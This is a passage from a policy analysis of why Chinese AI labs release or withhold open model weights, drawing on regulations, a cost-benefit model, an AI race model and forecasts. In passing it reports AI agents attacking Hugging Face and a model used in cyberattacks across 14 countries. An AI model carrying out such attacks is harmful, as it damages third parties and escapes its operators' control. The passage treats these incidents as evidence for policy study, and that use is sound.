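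Other parts of the government were also pressing the companies. In early November the planning agency announced that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers and wanted security measures built in during development. This announcement and the CAC's September warnings about frontier models gave labs reason to expect some kind of safety rules whatever happened to the export catalogue. That expectation is therefore a more plausible cause than Announcement 48, though it is vaguer and harder to test.

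### Incidents, customers and European law

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a month before Z.ai's delay and three months before the draft, and the attack may have influenced both. A CAC official warned of similar behaviour in September, and MOFCOM warned in October that AI technology could spread out of control. If the labs and the ministries were reacting to the same events, their actions would coincide even if neither had influenced the other. The incidents also explain why the precautions concentrated on hacking. The draft alone can't explain that, because most of its AI items concern other things.

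American labs have continued to provide examples. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. The postponement came too late to influence Moonshot or Tencent, but it makes it easier for a Chinese lab to defend a delay to its investors.

Customer pressure is a weaker explanation for why some labs cut cyber ability. Foreign businesses that build on Chinese models would rather not depend on one that hackers are known to use, and CrowdStrike's October report gave them reason to worry. ByteDance has also linked safety to large-scale deployment in its recruitment. But security companies are customers too, and they want models that are good at finding flaws. None of the cautious labs seems to have cited a customer's demand as its reason for the cuts.

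European law could have more effect on what the labs document. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. As adopted, the Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about twice that, so some Chinese models would fall under the European duties while remaining far below MOFCOM's computing threshold. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. The EU considered adjusting its threshold after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

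The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which its drafters describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as voluntary. Under the code, developers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks where necessary. DeepSeek called its December document a policy summary on "systemic risk" management, and the document's four risk areas are close to the code's, so someone at DeepSeek had probably read the code.

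DeepSeek's use of the term "systemic risk" doesn't show that it acted because of the EU AI Act. The company explains the term as a common name for the potentially far-reaching consequences of frontier models and treats it as interchangeable with "frontier risk", according to 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper. Its policy takes its red lines from the Shanghai framework, and no published account reports that it cites EU law. ChinaTechNews mentions the Act, but only in its own comment that organisations under the Act may still have to test downloaded weights themselves. European duties may therefore explain some of DeepSeek's vocabulary and its decision to publish a summary, but they don't explain why Moonshot and Tencent filtered their training data, since the Act doesn't require developers to remove hacking ability.

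It is also unclear how committed DeepSeek is to the document. Guancha found on 4 December, the day after publication, that it was gone from the company's website, and relied on copies other users had saved. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the removal. DeepSeek may have removed the document to correct it or because an official objected. The company's next model card should show whether it still considers the policy in force.

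## Why a lab would or would not hold a model back

Chinese rules still leave most decisions about open weights to the developer. A lab with a strong new model has to weigh what it would gain by publishing the weights against what it might lose, including any penalty from the state.

### The decision as a calculation

A simple inequality describes the choice. A lab that looks only to its own interests publishes the weights if

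b > s × Δp × H + k

- *b* is the private gain from openness: how much better off the lab is if it publishes the weights than if it offers the model only as a hosted service.
- *H* is the size of the harm that someone could cause with the weights, such as the damage from a large cyberattack.
- *Δp* ("delta p") is how much publication raises the probability of that harm.
- *s* is the share of the expected added harm that falls on the lab, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.
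- *k* is the penalty the lab expects from the state, allowing for the chance that it never comes. If the state rewards openness, k is negative.

Suppose, for illustration rather than as estimates, that b is $200 million, H is $50 billion, Δp is 2% and s is 5%. Publication adds $1 billion of expected harm, but the lab bears only $50 million of it, so it publishes unless k exceeds $150 million. The lab may judge the danger correctly and still publish, because other people bear the remaining $950 million. Without a state penalty, it would hold back only if its share of the harm were above 20%.

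The calculation changes if the model leads the field. Attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere, so Δp might be 10% instead of 2%.

| Case | Δp | Harm the lab bears | k | Total cost to the lab | Choice if b is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, no state action | 2% | $50 million | 0 | $50 million | Publish |
| Follower, state penalty | 2% | $50 million | $200 million | $250 million | Withhold |
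| Leader, no state action | 10% | $250 million | 0 | $250 million | Withhold |
| Leader, state rewards openness | 10% | $250 million | −$100 million | $150 million | Publish |

There are good reasons to think s is small. A victim would have to trace an attack to a particular model, and a copy on the attacker's machine sends the developer no records. Permissive licences also disclaim liability. But a company with a high market value has more to lose. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. A gain of $200 million would be almost twice that revenue but only 0.3% of the market value. A popular release that raised the share price by 1% would be worth $650 million to shareholders, and a scandal could cost them as much.

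The inequality predicts what a self-interested lab would do. It can't show whether publication is good for society, because it leaves out what users gain from a free model, which could be more than $1 billion. It also leaves out any concern the lab's staff have for other people, which would have the same effect as a larger s.

### What a lab gains from openness

An open release can make an unknown company famous. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how openness could help them find investors and staff. Qian reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs do and that a shortage of computing power leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. A lab with these disadvantages in hiring can still offer researchers the chance to publish work that people around the world will use.

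Free models also spread quickly. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than US developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. These counts don't measure how many users later become paying customers.

A lab that withholds its weights may lose users to a competitor that releases them, so the gain from openness depends partly on what competitors do. In 2024, Alibaba's licence limited the largest Qwen 2.5 model to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. A year later, both companies were releasing stronger models under permissive licences. Meinhardt and colleagues say the success of permissive models put pressure on other developers to release openly.

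Scarce chips raise b further, because a lab that can't serve many customers gives up less hosting revenue by publishing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Huawei partly compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system, but that helps much more with training a model than with lowering the cost of each answer.

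### What reduces the gain

Labs need revenue, and releasing a model's weights lets other companies earn some of it. A cloud company can host the model and undercut the developer, and a rival lab can modify the model and sell the result. Graylin found that text models earn little inside China, so the labs increasingly depend on customers abroad, who are also the most able to buy the same model from a local host.

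Developers are trying to recover some of this money. Webster notes that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside hosts when it resumed publishing weights for its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. If large cloud companies pay, b rises and labs have less reason to close their models. Collecting from small hosts, or from businesses that run the model privately, would be much harder.

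More computing power might lead Chinese labs to withhold more weights, even if they were no more worried about safety. Triolo expected Chinese developers to gain more domestic chip clusters by the end of 2026, along with better access to Nvidia hardware outside China. A lab with enough chips to serve its own customers loses more by giving its model away. By the same logic, US limits on chip sales may be helping to keep Chinese models open.

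DeepSeek faces less of this pressure. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. The state's wishes probably matter more to DeepSeek than hosting revenue.

### What the state can add or take away

Beijing could make the penalty for releasing a model (k) larger than any plausible benefit (b). Webster says the government can certainly stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. A lab therefore knows that the penalty could be enormous but has to guess how likely it is. Lab leaders told Graylin that, as of July, they had felt no pressure to close their models.

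A company may act on its guess about what officials want before any rule exists. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that Chinese technology firms anticipate the state's priorities to earn rewards, rather than merely complying with rules. On this account, a lab would publish its model if officials seemed to favour openness, and reduce the model's hacking ability if they seemed worried about hacking.

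The subsidies Sun describes don't make k negative by themselves. One Beijing development zone refunds 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't, up to 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million). The refund depends on which chips the firm uses, not on whether it publishes its weights, and even the maximum is tiny compared with a b of $200 million. Goodwill from officials could be worth far more, but its value is hard to estimate.

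In principle, a state could set k at $950 million in the example and make the lab face the full expected harm. A government that counts only harm to its own country might choose not to. If a tenth of the harm fell on China, Beijing would weigh $100 million against the lab's gain of $200 million and could rationally allow the release. An attack on Chinese infrastructure would increase the harm to China, as would foreign blame for a disaster involving a Chinese model, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid.

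### The follower's argument

A lab behind the frontier can argue that its marginal risk, Δp, is close to zero because attackers already have access to better models. DeepSeek makes this kind of argument in its relative thresholds. The argument is more convincing the further behind the lab is.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking ability.

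| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking ability | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against US models, general ability | About 6 months |

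Even a single source can give different estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, but it also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in jumps. An open model may match a closed one from four months ago and still need more than four months to reach today's best.

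UK AISI's estimate comes mainly from short tasks. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the institute ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, on which GLM-5.2 scored closest to a model released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer in tests on simulated networks, which are more like real attacks because the model has to carry out many steps in sequence.

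Some measures show almost no gap between US and Chinese models. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the leading US model just 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". After Kimi K3's release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). But front-end coding skill has little to do with the danger of publishing weights, and K3 was still far behind the leading US models on ExploitBench.

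K3 did better on another hacking test. The security firm Irregular uses CyScenarioBench to test long attack scenarios, and at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models first solved some scenarios in early 2026 and that K3 had now done so too. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tasks. The gap in hacking therefore seems to be about half a year in mid-2026, though it varies a good deal between tasks.

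### Does the follower's argument hold?

Labs that make this argument treat a closed US model as if attackers already had it. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 1% with the open models now available and would be 3% if a lab published a stronger one. Measured against other open models, Δp is two percentage points. The lab replies that a closed US model is better still, but that model's developer can filter requests, ban accounts or restrict access to approved users. If attackers get past those controls often enough to raise the chance from 1% to 1.5%, Δp falls to 1.5 points, and it would fall to zero only if the controls didn't hinder attackers at all.

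For most attackers, the risk a new open model adds depends on how much better it is than the best model they can already download. A Chinese lab can be six months behind the United States and still add a great deal of risk, because Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open models. The argument that a lab behind the frontier adds little risk is much stronger for the second-best open model than for the best.

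A gap still helps defenders. If the best closed model can find new kinds of flaws ten months before an open one can, software companies with access to it have ten months to make repairs. A four-month gap gives them less than half that time. The Decoder reports that UK AISI gave this warning when it published its estimate. As the gap closes, defenders have less time to prepare before an open release gives attackers the same ability, so Δp rises.

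Labs can also argue that a competitor will soon publish something just as good. Özcan and colleagues observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a rival will match the lab's model in two months, withholding the weights prevents only two months of added risk. If Δp is 2% over a year, two months account for about 0.33%, or $167 million of expected harm in the first example. The lab's 5% share of that is about $8 million, and almost any penalty would matter more.

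Every lab can make the same calculation and expect its rivals to publish, and if they all do, each will have been right. If all of them held back, they would eliminate the full year's risk, but no lab can do that alone, whatever its views on safety.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this kind of trap. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, σ, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). (The paper's own symbol for safety is s, which already stands for the lab's share of the harm above.)

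A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability σ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same σ, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, two things happen:

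1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth σ × e more than letting an equally safe rival win, so the expected gain is ε × σ × e / μ.
2. If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which gives

σ = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60%. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because winning then depends more on skill than on skipping precautions.

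Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if both know everything. With full information, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, so it takes fewer precautions as the second team gets closer. Amodei similarly claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If he is right, a Chinese lab that narrows the gap makes US labs less careful, even if it is careful itself.

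### Where the race model fits poorly

In the race model, there is a single finish line and the winner takes everything. Chinese labs, by contrast, release new models every few months, and the lab in second place still finds customers. Precautions also slow a team's research in the race model, whereas a lab that withholds weights can keep training. It does lose users and reputation, which may help its rivals later.

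The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, including the team that caused it. That is a reasonable assumption about losing control of a very powerful AI, but not about a cyberattack on a foreign hospital, which would barely affect the lab whose weights the attackers used. Moonshot would presumably rather lose customers to Alibaba than see a global catastrophe, so enmity between Chinese labs is probably low, and the model predicts great caution when enmity is low. For ordinary misuse, a lab's small share of the harm explains carelessness better than rivalry does.

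A state can also change the incentives for all the labs under its authority. Armstrong and colleagues noted that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium. Suppose that $120 million of the $200 million gain in the first example comes from users who would otherwise go to a rival's open model. If no Chinese lab may publish, those users have fewer places to go, and b falls to $80 million. The lab still bears $50 million of the expected harm, so a penalty above $30 million is enough to deter it from publishing, compared with more than $150 million for a lab acting alone. The CAC imposed a common delay in 2023, when it made all Chinese companies wait to launch their chatbots.

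Common rules are much harder to impose across borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control races to the bottom, but seldom those beyond the reach of a sovereign state. A Chinese rule wouldn't bind an open-weight developer in France or the United States, so some of the $120 million would still be at risk.

Labs can also watch each other and respond over time, while the teams in the 2013 model choose once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. They can race forever only when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing becomes possible, but it is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities. Information therefore helps in this model but does harm in the older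 one, probably because a firm that slows down needs to see that its rival has slowed down too. If so, Chinese labs' reluctance to publish test results makes restraint harder for everyone.

Finally, the older model ends with the first disaster, so nobody can learn from one. In practice, labs have had smaller accidents, and a follower can learn from the leader's. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. He thinks Chinese officials may be counting on this to give them time to block an open release or require a fix. With a gap of four to seven months, a US lab would have to disclose the danger, and the officials would have to notice it and act quickly. They would not get this warning if a Chinese model were ahead in the dangerous ability.

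## What people in the labs and outside analysts expect

Statements by lab staff and forecasts by analysts are weaker evidence than releases, tests or rules. Lab employees speak with investors, regulators and their employer listening, and most analysts see the labs from outside.

### What people in the labs say

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent in 2025. Ding and Anderson quote his warning, from a speech in Hong Kong in November 2026, that models would soon be able to do real harm. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* reports that he also urged all Chinese companies, and any other company that releases open models, to take safety seriously. He expects biology to be harder to control than hacking because harmful and beneficial uses are harder to separate. If so, Tencent's method for Hy4, leaving out attack material and keeping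 defensive material, would work less well for biology.

Yao favours a mix of open and closed models, which he thinks would strengthen defences, according to Inc. Russia. That position suits Tencent, which had launched Hy4 as an open model days earlier. Tencent says Hy4's biological ability is well below its own high-risk threshold, so Yao's warning about future models doesn't count against Hy4. Inc. Russia also mentions a report, presented by Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, that warned of high risks to public health from models that can design pathogens.

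An unnamed engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, NDTV Profit reports, citing Nikkei Asia. His objection concerns who would control AI during a slowdown, so he could still support careful testing before a release. He speaks only for himself, and his employer had its own reasons to dislike the proposal. DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion and had built its following on open models. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

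According to AiF, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that he saw no advantage in closed models and asked what good it had done ByteDance to keep its model closed. DeepSeek later made openness conditional.

At July's World AI Conference, lab leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that they felt no pressure to close their models, and they described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three possible explanations for the discrepancy in the conference report he wrote with colleagues: the labs didn't know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

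The last explanation has held up best. The Ministry of Commerce's October draft covers the weights of leading models but promises automatic licences for open releases. Ignorance is unlikely to be the explanation for Alibaba and Z.ai, at least, since both reportedly joined closed-door talks on the subject from June. A lab leader could have known about those talks and still said truthfully that nobody was pressing the lab to close anything.

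Graylin also found that the labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules they already find burdensome, and seldom as a research priority of their own. Several people told him that US chip restrictions make safety worse, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. Chinese labs want the chips, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is also an admission that they might skimp on testing when resources are tight.

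His account is close to an interview study, but he doesn't name most of his contacts or say how many there were, how he chose them or what he asked. Showing how common these views are among Chinese researchers would require a survey with a published sample and questions.

### Whether labs would hold back without an order

If safety is mainly a matter of compliance, labs may not restrain themselves until someone tells them to. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer raised a similar doubt in December 2025, when DeepSeek published no safety tests with V3.2. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that a later model eventually would be, and that a lab that didn't test would find out only after publishing the weights. DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside evaluation and promised to test every model it considers for open release. That addresses much of his complaint on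 paper, although no release has yet tested the promise.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, doesn't expect labs to keep their best models open forever, partly because they need income to train the next model and partly because the security services would object to sharing hacking tools. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk staff article from July 2026, he accepts that the heads of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot sincerely believe in open source. But unlike the chipmaker Nvidia, their labs don't have a second business that profits when models are free. The need for income could make closed weights more common even if no lab became more cautious.

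Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, is more optimistic. In his 2025 article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he argues that Chinese leaders regard safety as a condition for moving fast. He points out that regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products for breaking the rules, and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. These figures show that the regulators are active, but they provide little evidence about whether a lab would choose to withhold a profitable model. Tse also has a stake in the answer, since his organisation advises on AI safety in China and has evaluated a model at DeepSeek's request.

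Observers also differ on how far Chinese and Western experts agree about the risks. Kristy Loke, a research fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, thinks the risks Xi described in his speech at the conference overlap with Western worries about misuse and loss of control, though the language differs. But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. They paid little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and Graylin found loss of control largely absent from the labs' priorities.

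Paul Triolo, who wrote about the same conference, saw a major change in thinking since 2025 and a growing network of institutes that can evaluate models. He also found little public evidence that the most capable institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, could demand access to a company's model before release. Loke, Graylin and Triolo could all be right if safety specialists in the two countries mostly agree but have little say over what Chinese companies release.

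### What might change Beijing's policy

Webster argued in August 2026 that Beijing had not decided how to balance open models against control, which makes confident predictions of a crackdown premature. He considers several possible triggers:

- *Dissent.* He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models. China already monitors its internet closely, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.
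- *Hacking.* A more capable model could tip the balance, but China already considers itself very vulnerable to foreign hackers. He finds it hard to say what new ability would change that.
- *Biology or chemistry.* Proof that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might alarm the leadership. Officials could still respond by making labs filter training data or train in refusals, without banning open weights.
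- *A major incident.* This could stop the most advanced open releases without ending the rest.

He adds that companies might close models on their own, for business or safety reasons. He also distrusts the question of when Beijing will ban open weights, because outsiders who keep asking it may be assuming that Chinese leaders must eventually share their fears.

In the podcast edition of ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, also from July, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects the CAC to add hacking tests to the filing that companies already complete before launching a public service. In an early sign of this, the regulator had just made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code, during a campaign to clean up AI applications.

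Sheehan expects that if a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, its release would resemble Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would get the model first and fix their systems. Companies would get it next, and the weights might eventually become public. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, also expects this kind of delayed release, because a model that can find flaws can help repair them.

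But filing mostly doesn't cover downloads, so the CAC would have to extend it before it could reliably stop a lab from publishing weights.

Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the policy advisory firm Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. According to the firm's summary of a podcast recorded soon after Xi's September visit to Washington, only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's policy on open weights. The firm adds that China's handling of Covid-19 suggests Beijing would close itself off and not share what had happened. Outsiders might then see open releases stop and learn the reason much later, if at all.

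Sheehan expects officials to act once a model is capable enough, while Schaefer expects them to act after something has gone wrong. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because if officials wait for an incident before making a rule, they can't recall the model that caused it.

Events up to early December don't settle the disagreement. CrowdStrike's October report linked a DeepSeek model to attacks in 14 countries, and open releases continued, so an incident would have to be worse than that, or affect China more directly, to change the policy. The CAC showed no public sign of adding hacking tests to the filing process. The government's main new measure against AI hacking tools was a draft export ban from the Ministry of Commerce. But the larger part of Sheehan's forecast depends on a jump in capability that hasn't clearly happened. Webster's view has held up, since the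 October draft restricts leading models and eases open releases at the same time. This is weak support, though, because almost any mix of measures would fit a government that hasn't made up its mind.

The four ChinaTalk writers made their disagreement easier to measure by giving probabilities for what would happen once China had a model like Mythos.

| Writer | Released with little intervention | Staged access, starting with the state | Kept secret by the state |
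|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Jordan Schneider gives most weight to the security services. He argues that the benefits of openness are spread widely, while the harm from shared hacking tools would fall on the part of the state least willing to accept it. Aqib became more confident in an ordinary release after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. Lily thinks the party wants developers to have good tools, but worries that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI industry. Irene Zhang points to China's history of secret weapons programmes and considers a model easier to hide than a factory, though outsiders could never confirm the outcome she favours if the secrecy worked.

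These writers work together and had read much the same evidence, yet their estimates for a secret model range from 10% to 45%. The average of 22.5% would hide how uncertain they are. Agreement among the analysts should also carry less weight than it seems to, because their sources overlap. Webster, the ChinaTalk writers and all three conference observers quoted above discuss Xi's July speech, and both ChinaTalk and Graylin rely on the same Reuters reporting about export restrictions. If that reporting was incomplete, several forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

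### When a Chinese model might match Mythos

*China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk guessed China would match Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards that Anthropic released to the public, in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". ChinaTalk's account of the exchange, which took place in June, is that Tang said China would match Mythos itself before the end of 2026. Both men sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and Tang was speaking just after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had come second to Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding.

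The confusion matters because matching Fable 5 as a general product is different from matching Mythos as a hacking tool. The forecasts below use several milestones.

| Forecaster | When made | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | June 2026 | A Chinese rival to Fable 5, probably in the first quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Tang | June 2026 | A Chinese rival to Fable 5 sooner than that | Met in front-end coding by Kimi K3 in July; not shown more broadly |
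| Sentinel | April 2026 | An open model with Mythos-level abilities, on average by 15 December 2026 | Not shown |
| Sentinel | After April 2026 | 73% chance of a Chinese model scoring at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027 | Not yet due |
| IAPS, a US think tank | By July 2026 | A Chinese model on a par with Mythos in February 2027 | Not yet due |

Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave its December date a 90% interval from May 2026 to May 2028, so a miss by a few months would not be surprising. One of its forecasters warned in a reply to a reader that a chip shortage could break the trend.

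A simple baseline gives similar dates. Anthropic had announced Mythos by April 2026, although it restricted access. Epoch AI puts the gap between US and Chinese models at seven months on average and 14 months at the longest, so a Chinese equivalent would arrive around November 2026 at the average gap and around June 2027 at the longest. However, this baseline is based on general ability, and Chinese models were further behind in exploiting software flaws than in finding them.

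The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that it could reach nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases as a result. US labs had also made it harder to train other models on their models' answers. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Part of that difference probably comes from recent changes to the index that slightly lowered Chinese models' standing. Fable 5.2 is also newer than Mythos Preview, so a Chinese lab could fall further behind Fable 5.2 and still reach Mythos Preview's April level on time.

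Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans tend to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole industry. Tang's reply to Musk stated an ambition. MiniMax's December account of M4, which comes closest to claiming abilities like those of Mythos, is also partly a statement of ambition, and no outside reviewer has published a confirmation of it.

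If reviewers confirm it, Sentinel's date will have been close for a Chinese model, but not for an open one until the weights are released. Like the staged rollout Sheehan expected, MiniMax's plan gives approved security institutions the full abilities first. The difference is that, as far as is publicly known, the company chose the plan itself.
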